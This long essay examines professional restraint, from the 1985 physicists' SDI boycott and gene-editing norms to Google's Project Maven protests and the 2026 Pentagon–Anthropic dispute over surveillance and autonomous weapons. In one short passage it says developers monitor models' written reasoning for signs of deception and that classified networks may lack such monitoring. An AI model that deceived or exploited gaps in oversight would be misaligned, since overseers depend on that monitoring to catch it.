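In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as Star Wars. Two years later physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge, reproduced by the American Physical Society, "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In *After the Boycott*, Steve Nadis (1988) counted more than 7,000 American signers, including 57% of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated physics departments.

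The signers turned down funding from SDI, whose budget rose from $980 million in 1983 to a proposed $5.7 billion for 1988. They also risked other grants, since a Pentagon undersecretary had told the Senate that he was not keen to fund outspoken critics, even for basic research. But professors could usually apply elsewhere. Staff at government and industrial laboratories had little say over who paid for their work, and for some of them signing would have been close to promising to resign, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986). Instead, they wrote to Congress asking it to limit the programme. Belfield points out that almost all members of the AI community are employees, so most of them are in a position more like that of the laboratory staff than that of the professors.

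An SDI spokesman told Nadis that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". The official in charge of recruiting scientists said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. The Pentagon could also get around university bans on military work. According to another article in the same magazine, a research centre near Houston took military programmes, separated the classified parts from the unclassified ones, and passed the unclassified work to its member universities. Many professors and students working under such arrangements did not know that the Pentagon was paying for their work.

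The pledge probably did more as publicity. General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, admitted that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact", and by late 1987 Congress was trying to cut $2 billion from Reagan's SDI request. By then the pledge's organisers were tired, and most signers had returned to their research. Nobody can say how much the boycott contributed to the proposed cut, because Nadis was writing for an activist magazine and physicists were also publishing studies showing that the shield would not work.

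The physicists' objections varied. In a 1986 poll of 549 physicists, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it.

### Gene-edited babies and mirror bacteria

Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that later generations inherit the changes. Scientists never clearly agreed to refrain from it. After an international summit in 2015, many journalists described the organisers' statement as a call for a moratorium, but prominent scientists almost immediately insisted that none was needed. In 2017 a report by two American national academies concluded that clinical trials "should be permitted" for a compelling reason and under strict oversight, as Medical Xpress (2020) recounts. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited embryos to resist HIV, he claimed to have met the academies'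 criteria.

Other scientists condemned him. Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* reports their objections that the babies had not been at high risk of HIV and that the editing might have introduced harmful mutations. His university dismissed him, and a court in Shenzhen then sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Quartz reported that three babies had been born with edited DNA and that two of his collaborators also received prison sentences.

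Even after the scandal, scientists did not settle on a firm rule. The organisers of the 2018 summit called germline editing "irresponsible at this time" but asked in the same statement for a roadmap towards using it, according to The Conversation. In March 2019 other scientists, including two pioneers of CRISPR editing, called for a moratorium.

Biologists have been much clearer about mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, but all known life uses the same ones. A bacterium made of the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science*. They asked researchers not to build such bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed it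 was safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. But the group thought the technology was at least ten years away, so researchers who complied gave up only a distant goal, and could still make mirror-image molecules for medicines.

### When restraint held

Six conditions might explain why some of these efforts lasted. The scores in the table are rough judgements, and a few famous cases cannot prove causation.

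| Case | Small community | Funders or journals could refuse | Low commercial value | Safer substitute | Law behind the norm | Short, defined period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Collapsed in three weeks |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Held until the government took over |
| Rotblat, 1944 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Project continued |
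| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Held for the whole pause |
| SDI pledge, 1985 | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Programme continued |
| Germline editing, 2018 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, in China | No | One scientist broke it and went to prison |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Hardly tested yet |
| **Autonomous agents** | Partly | No | No | Partly | Mostly no | No | |

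The two attempts to keep fission secret are the most useful comparison because they involved many of the same people and the same science. By 1940 editors were sending every paper through one committee, so a physicist could not easily publish on his own. The war had also begun, and Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. A common enemy made American physicists willing to withhold their results, whereas fear of China gives American AI companies a reason to develop agents faster.

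Autonomous agents don't fully meet any of the six conditions. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, but a great many programmers can build an agent around an existing model. Companies can sell agents without going through a journal or funding agency, and agents earn a lot of money. An agent that asks for approval is a safer substitute, but many experienced users switch approvals off.

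A short time limit would be the easiest condition to add. Berg's group asked biologists to postpone only two kinds of experiment and promised a meeting to decide what to do next. AI researchers could similarly agree not to build self-sovereign agents until a fixed date.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Critics of these comparisons say that software is too easy to copy. Repeating the Chinese experiment, which involved three babies, would require a laboratory, embryos and willing parents, but when a developer publishes an agent, thousands of people can run it the same day. Joliot's paper spread in a similar way, and his refusal alone was enough to end the 1939 agreement. Suppose that each developer who could publish a dangerous agent is independently 95% likely to keep to a norm against it. The chance that all of them keep to it is about 77% (0.95⁵) with five developers and about 8%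 with fifty.

This objection is strongest against a norm about what people build with existing models. A norm about the pace of development would need to cover only the few companies that can afford to train the next generation of models, a smaller group than the biologists of 1974.

The bigger difference for those companies is money. The NIH could withhold a biologist's grant, but AI companies pay for their own research. A Quartz article comparing AI with Asilomar noted that a handful of secretive companies dominate the field and, to stay ahead of rivals, have released tools they admit are flawed. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the Asilomar approach, applied to AI, restricts public debate and strengthens the industry's control over its own rules. The organisers of the original meeting also limited debate. They ruled out discussion of military uses and of the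 genetic engineering of humans, and decided against inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to talk about who would control the technology.

But companies sometimes adapt to a safety rule when it leaves them something to sell. Under the NIH rules, scientists needed a laboratory of the highest security level to clone the natural human insulin gene. Boyer had founded a company, Genentech, in 1976, and he did not want to work in such a laboratory. Yi describes how Boyer instead hired chemists to build an artificial gene, which the rules did not restrict because they were aimed at unknown fragments of animal and virus DNA. In December 1977 Genentech announced that it had used this method to clone a human hormone. AI companies could adapt in a similar way to a rule that agents must get approval before irreversible actions. A company could design an agent that moves files to a recoverable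 folder instead of deleting them, so that it interrupts customers for approval less often.

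## Project Maven and employee refusals from 2018 to 2025

People who argue that AI engineers can make a company give something up usually cite Google and Project Maven. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company let it lapse. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and by 2026 the programme was far larger than when Google worked on it.

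### A secret contract

In 2017 American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. That April Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven to have software review the footage first. The software would look for 38 classes of objects, mainly for the fight against the Islamic State, according to the Defense Department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Colonel Drew Cukor, the programme's chief, hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

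Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes executives discussing whether to reveal the deal. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud business, called it "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, who handled government sales, predicted that the news would get out anyway and suggested releasing it on Google's own terms, but Google did not announce the deal.

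Google staff learned of the project in late February 2018 through an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron made it public in March in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, reporting that the system could also track individuals as they came and went from different places. Google replied that it was supplying open-source software for unclassified images, and that the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". But the military used some drones to kill people, and analysts' work on the footage helped it find targets.

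Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Reported numbers of signatures differ mainly because people kept signing. Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, cites over 3,000 in April. Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 in mid-May, and the total passed 4,000 by the start of June. More than 1,000 AI researchers signed a separate letter supporting the employees, according to the Software Ethics Casebook.

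About a dozen employees resigned. Some objected to using AI in drone warfare at all, while others were angrier that executives had become less open about controversial decisions. One told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google, and so saw no reason to stay.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" once the contract ended in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but it continued the work for another nine months.

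### Why Google gave way

Greene had told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million. In emails, Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and predicted that the programme would grow to $250 million a year.

Under the bargaining rule, managers give way when they expect departures to cost more than the project is worth. Suppose each departure cost Google $1 million, less than in the 2026 example because pay was lower in 2018. An AI specialist with little experience then earned $300,000 to $500,000, according to a newspaper report that Belfield quotes. The dozen resignations would have cost $12 million, less than even the existing contract, so Google's managers must have been worried about something else.

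Managers may have expected more people to leave. If the programme had reached $250 million a year and a fifth of that was profit, 50 departures, only one in 80 of the people who signed, would have cancelled out a year's profit. But managers might also have feared that dropping Maven would lose them the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, under which one company would run much of the Pentagon's cloud computing. Black called the two programmes "directly related".

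The rule also leaves out Google's public image, which was probably more important than either. Greene said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Google had taken in $110 billion the year before, so even $250 million would have been under a quarter of 1% of its revenue. Dropping Maven was a fairly cheap way to end the stories about drones that its customers were reading.

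A week later Google published its AI principles. It promised not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. The principles fell short of the ban on all warfare technology that employees had asked for. They might not even have ruled out Maven, since Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to label pictures.

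### Who did the work instead

Tadjdeh reported in *Google Versus The Pentagon* that some current and former Pentagon officials feared Google's departure would have "disastrous effects". Palantir, a data company that works closely with the military, became the programme's main industry partner shortly afterwards. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft earned $30 million from related contracts that began in 2019, and Amazon $20 million from one that began in 2020.

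Google didn't leave Project Maven entirely. Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that an unnamed company was taking over Google's part and would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the company.

In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the value of Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, the programme's main software, from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion (Maher 2025, *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that the system now combines drone video with many other sources, labels possible targets, and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike each one. People still check the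 labels and order the strikes. In military exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

This is close to the sceptics' prediction. The Pentagon wanted Maven badly and could pay for it, so almost all the work that Google gave up probably got done eventually. Google's withdrawal may have delayed the programme, but nobody has shown by how much. In 2020, Belfield thought the protests had paused the military's relationship with technology companies and might have complicated it permanently.

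### Dragonfly, JEDI and the walkout

In August 2018 Google employees learned of Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored search engine in China, and wrote another open letter. Two employees complained that protesting against one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Jack Poulson, a Google AI researcher, resigned over Dragonfly. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

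Poulson later searched public procurement records and found Microsoft's and Amazon's drone contracts. His *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* describes the two companies' payments as being for work on Maven. He had given up his influence inside Google, but from outside he could tell employees of other companies what their employers were doing.

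Google dropped out of the JEDI competition in October 2018. A spokesperson said the company couldn't be sure the contract would fit its AI principles (Wagner, 2018, *Google announces withdrawal from DoD's JEDI cloud contract*). If that was the whole reason, the Maven protest had cost Google a chance at far more money than Maven was worth. But Conger and Cameron had pointed out in March that Amazon and Microsoft offered cloud services designed for secret government data and Google did not, so Google may have given up a contract it was unlikely to win.

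The largest protest of the year was over Google's handling of sexual harassment, not AI. In November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors, five times as many people as had signed the Maven letter, stopped work for a day. They helped end a rule that forced full-time employees to take their complaints to private arbitrators instead of the courts. Google could drop the rule without giving up a customer.

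Other employee campaigns had less success. In June 2018 employees of Microsoft, Amazon and the business software company Salesforce published letters about their employers' dealings with American immigration agencies, and Belfield lists these among the campaigns that had not clearly succeeded. Two years later, after the police killing of George Floyd, more than 1,600 Google employees asked the company to stop selling to police forces, according to Fortune (2020). Google did not agree.

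### The Nimbus firings and the end of the pledge

Google became much less tolerant of protest. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees who opposed it held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and continued the contract. The group behind the protest said the number fired reached about 50 within a week.

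In terms of the bargaining rule, Google chose to accept the loss of those employees, which showed everyone else how little a similar threat would achieve. Many of them may also have been easier to replace than leading AI researchers. But nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the laboratory's staff, signed a letter against military contracts the same year, according to Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*. They argued that the contracts broke Google's own AI principles. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were also about 5% of Google's staff, which was then some 85,000, but the DeepMind letter didn't end Google's military work.

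Microsoft's record in 2025 was more mixed. The company fired several employees who had protested against its work for Israel. But in September, it cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the press reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. This met a small part of employees' demand that Microsoft end all its work for the Israeli military, and the press deserves much of the credit.

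In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, said that Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Employees had found out about Maven through a mailing list. Without the lists, an engineer who is waiting for others to object first, as in Granovetter's model, is less likely to hear when they do.

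Laura Nolan added that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers' position. General-purpose models have also made refusal harder. In 2018 an engineer could ask not to work on Maven, because it was a separate project with its own contract. An engineer who improves Google's Gemini models today improves them for every customer, including the military, so there is no separate military assignment to refuse.

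Google had returned to military work before it changed its principles. In December 2022, it and three other companies won shares of the Pentagon's replacement for the JEDI cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025, Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance after six years and eight months. In a post, Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together (Fortune, 2025). Six years earlier, Hassabis had advised researchers to vote with their feet. In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, despite another staff letter.

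Nobody in these disputes asked a company to limit what an AI system could do without a person's approval. The Maven protesters came closest, because some of them believed that people, not algorithms, should be responsible for classifying drone images. But they were objecting to the use of AI in war, and the software only labelled images. In its 2018 principles, Google promised that its AI would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control", but a coding agent that works alone all night and shows its user the results in the morning could arguably meet that standard.

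## National-security pressure and the Pentagon dispute of 2026

The Pentagon let Google leave Project Maven in 2018. But in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control, the government declared the company a risk to national security and tried to stop defence contractors from doing business with it.

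### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic was willing to do military work. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave other customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

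That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon AI contract.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that the word "lawful" offered little protection against it. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

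His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly technical. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence but that today's models were too unreliable to control them, and he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. This norm is weaker than the 2018 pledge by several Google leaders, including Hassabis, not to support lethal autonomous weapons at all, because Anthropic's exception could lapse once the models were reliable enough.

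Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

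Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In March the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

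### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The government had first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin noted in her order that the Pentagon kept negotiating immediately after the designation and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

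The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't do things the Pentagon believed its contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems.

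On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

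The majority's reasoning creates a problem for any company that adopts a professional norm. Anthropic could enforce its exceptions only through the contract and couldn't see how the military used Claude. But a company known for strong convictions might one day build them into its product, so holding the norm more sincerely makes it easier for the Pentagon to call the company an unreliable supplier.

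### The letters

While Anthropic was resisting, Google and OpenAI employees published their joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The letter had just over 200 signatures in the first reports and more than 450 soon afterwards, nearly 400 of them from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at almost a thousand.

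OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. It announced limits ruling out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's position, and the deal provoked staff dissent, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Beatrice Nolan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

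It is hard to judge how much the backlash improved the contract, because OpenAI has published only part of it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Nolan that the contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. In September a lawsuit forced the release of a Pentagon document describing OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI denies accepting that wording (Puri, 2026, *Pentagon Demanded OpenAI Build AI That 'Rarely Says No' to Military Orders*).

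In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, also filed a court brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. The brief seems to have affected the Pentagon more than the signers' employers. Some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and the New York Times reported that the signatures added to their doubts. A military buyer has good reason to avoid a supplier whose staff may force it to drop a contract. But Google wanted the business, so its managers could answer those doubts by agreeing to more permissive terms.

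On 27 April more than 580 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and about a third stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. News that Google had signed a deal for such work came the same day. The letter had about a thousand names a week later, but Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

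Google's contract says its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Bullock reads the contract as also requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

### Alex Turner's attempt to stop the deal

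Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the contract, as he describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He guessed that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit but would care about losing a few stars, perhaps even one. He chose Dean, a leader of the Gemini project who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons.

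Relying on one person avoided a weakness of coalitions. Turner reasoned that if several senior people threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer some of them $15 million retention bonuses. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving would achieve anything. This is an example of the developer's dilemma, and it suggests that a small group of stars may be easier to break up than Olson's exception for small groups implies.

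About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act. Turner used his holidays to write 25 pages of possible contract terms. The terms would have prohibited autonomous targeting without human control while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member body appointed by the chief scientist would have reviewed contracts, and Google would have had to issue a yearly report telling its AI staff whenever it overruled the body.

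Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body, and Turner won't discuss the rest of their conversation. Turner then wrote to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They sent him to junior colleagues and never gave him a decision. Managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign. He learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that it had signed, and he left on 9 June without another job.

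Turner is most critical of people who had publicly opposed such weapons. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had campaigned against them for over a decade, agreed on stage at a February conference to seek a statement supporting companies against government coercion. His association promised its members a vote, but it held no vote and issued no statement. Its interim director gave Turner several reasons, including that Anthropic had already said it would not give way. Turner also argues that Dean and Hassabis had to explain how staying at Google fitted their pledge, say that they no longer held to it, or leave.

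Hassabis once tried to protect DeepMind with a semi-independent board, but Google refused. He told his biographer that he then decided it was more useful to build trust and have a seat "at the table". Turner replies in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis was at the table for the Pentagon contract, and the staff who objected got no binding concession.

On the forum LessWrong, readers of Turner's essay disagreed about how much power these people had. One thought the administration considered AI too important to leave its access to chance, and would have found a way around any refusal. Another wondered whether a company might sign and then quietly do a poor job of complying, as Bulgarian officials did with some Nazi demands. Turner answered that Google had promised to adapt its safeguards to the military's needs, and that he could think of nobody in its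 leadership who would try this.

Turner's evidence against Dean is indirect. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave, but Google might have heard such a threat and signed anyway. Dean left in August to found a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge, though he acknowledged that nothing public linked it to the Pentagon. Several other employees have said publicly that they resigned over the deal.

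Some DeepMind staff in London had already begun trying to join a union in 2025, partly over military contracts. One reply to Turner argued that technology workers need unions to gain real leverage. A union could organise a stoppage without asking anyone to resign, so managers would find it harder to defeat by offering bonuses to a few top employees.

### The case for military work

Supporters of "any lawful use" terms appeal to democratic control. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and officers answer to both, while a company's executives answer to none of these people. They argue that a company takes over part of an elected government's job when it decides which lawful operations may use its software. Altman made a related point when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

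The Pentagon also makes a practical argument that commanders need to know in wartime that their tools will work, and can't stop to ask whether a supplier's terms cover an operation. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, Anthropic was demanding a veto over uses the Pentagon wasn't planning.

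Anthropic accepts much of this case. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the government and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. But his example of purchased data weakens Parnell's assurance, because such surveillance can be legal. If the Pentagon did not intend either of the excepted uses, accepting the exceptions would have had little effect on it beyond setting a precedent.

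Lin agreed in her ruling that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked. It could have rejected Anthropic's terms, ended the contract and bought AI elsewhere, and elected officials would still have had full control of the military. The supply-chain label went further by making an example of Anthropic for refusing.

### What changes when the work concerns national security

A government threat to a laboratory's other business can weaken its staff's bargaining position. In the earlier invented example, each departure cost a laboratory $4 million, so managers would give up a $200 million contract if they expected more than 50 people to leave. Anthropic presented evidence that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.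 If refusing the contract in the example also put $2 billion of other business at risk, managers would refuse only if they expected more than 550 people to leave.

The damage to Anthropic seems to have been smaller than people feared. Hegseth backed down from the wider ban on contractors, as Turner notes, and Amazon and Google kept selling the company computing power. But Google had to decide in April, before either court's final ruling, and it had large government contracts to protect and antitrust cases to worry about.

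Officials also turned a disagreement over contract terms into a question of loyalty. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was putting American lives at risk. A charge of disloyalty is more dangerous to a company than one of greed or carelessness, because it frightens other customers and makes colleagues less willing to sign their names. Amodei seems to have anticipated this charge, since his statement opens with the importance of defeating autocratic adversaries.

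Secrecy makes a norm harder to enforce. The military keeps classified networks separate from the internet, so a supplier can't see what users ask its models or what they do with the answers. The April letter argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only by refusing all classified work. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed it, was especially worried about agents because they can act so independently. According to The Next Web, she compared the deal to handing over a powerful tool while giving up any control over its use.

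In 2018 Google's staff could at least find out that Maven existed and what its software did. A week after the 2026 deal, some employees had still not heard of it. Turner also raises a safety problem. Developers look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and he expects that a sealed military network would by default have nobody trained to do this.

Liguori was unusual in raising agent autonomy, since the letters mainly concerned weapons and surveillance. In March 2026 Google had given the Pentagon's three million staff eight ready-made agents for tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets. Anthropic, which refused to let Claude kill without human control, sells a coding agent that can be set to run without asking for approval. The dispute is good evidence about norms on military use, but weak evidence about whether researchers would restrain ordinary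 agents.

The argument about China is harder to answer, because it makes refusal look dangerous as well as disloyal. Its supporters expect China's armed forces to use AI whatever American engineers decide. They argue that if the best American laboratories refuse, democracies will be weaker and there will be no fewer autonomous weapons. Hassabis made a version of this argument when Google dropped its promises on weapons in 2025.

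Turner accepts the premise but denies that it justifies Google's terms. Google could have supplied the uses that help against China and prohibited the others by contract. Amodei also accepts the premise. He says in his statement that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The argument does not justify mass surveillance of Americans, which would not help the United States match any Chinese weapon.

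The national-security argument is much stronger for autonomous weapons. If China's drones could fire without waiting for a person, forces whose drones had to wait might lose. Anthropic's exception would probably not last long in that situation, because it depends on the weapons being unreliable, and the pressure to declare them reliable would be intense.

### Leaders who share the norm and leaders who don't

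Nobody at Anthropic had to threaten to resign for the company to refuse, because Amodei already held the norm. The company told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Staff had more influence afterwards. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, which may have made it harder for its leaders to back down.

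Google had made more written promises: its AI principles, DeepMind's 2018 pledge, and the 2014 agreement to buy DeepMind, which Hassabis says barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. None of these stopped the contract, because Google's leaders no longer wanted to refuse it and nobody outside the company could make them. Dean shared this norm and had far more leverage than an ordinary engineer, but he couldn't or didn't turn the norm into a binding term.

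Readers replying to Turner suggested that Anthropic's legal structure explains the difference, because it gives independent trustees the final say and lets the company put its mission before profit. Another reader doubted this, arguing that executives who wanted to cooperate could have found a loophole. Turner concludes that society can't rely on principled people standing firm, and he wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

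Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the two prohibited uses, as far as its contract could, but the Pentagon had other AI suppliers. By early May, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar "any lawful use" terms. Turner concedes that Elon Musk's xAI would have signed no matter what Google did. He thinks Google could still have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown its independence earlier, but OpenAI had signed two months before Google.

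## Open letters from 2015 to 2025 and what they changed

AI researchers had been publishing open letters for more than ten years when Google's staff wrote theirs in 2026. Some organisers credit their letters with influencing companies and governments, but a change that follows a letter can have other causes.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Suppose researchers publish a letter in March asking a company to make its agent request approval before it deletes files, and the company adds the approval step in June. The letter may have persuaded the managers, or they may have acted because an agent wiped a large customer's records in May.

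A letter is easier to credit with a change if its signers made a specific demand on a known date, because anyone can then check whether the change matched the demand and came afterwards. It also helps if the people who made the decision cited the letter as their reason, especially in private, where they had no audience to please. A change that cost the company money is better evidence than a profitable one, which it might have made anyway. No other explanation should fit the change equally well.

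The Maven letter does fairly well by these standards. It named one contract, and a Google executive admitted that the backlash had hurt the company, although Google gave up little money.

### One university and the United Nations

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that operate without meaningful human control. According to Belfield, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed it. Most of them gave up little by signing, because they did no weapons work.

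Governments began formal talks on a possible ban in November 2017. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, had agreed in late 2013 to consider the subject, so the letter can't have put it on their agenda. But Belfield credits the AI community with a key role in establishing the talks, partly through private conversations with diplomats.

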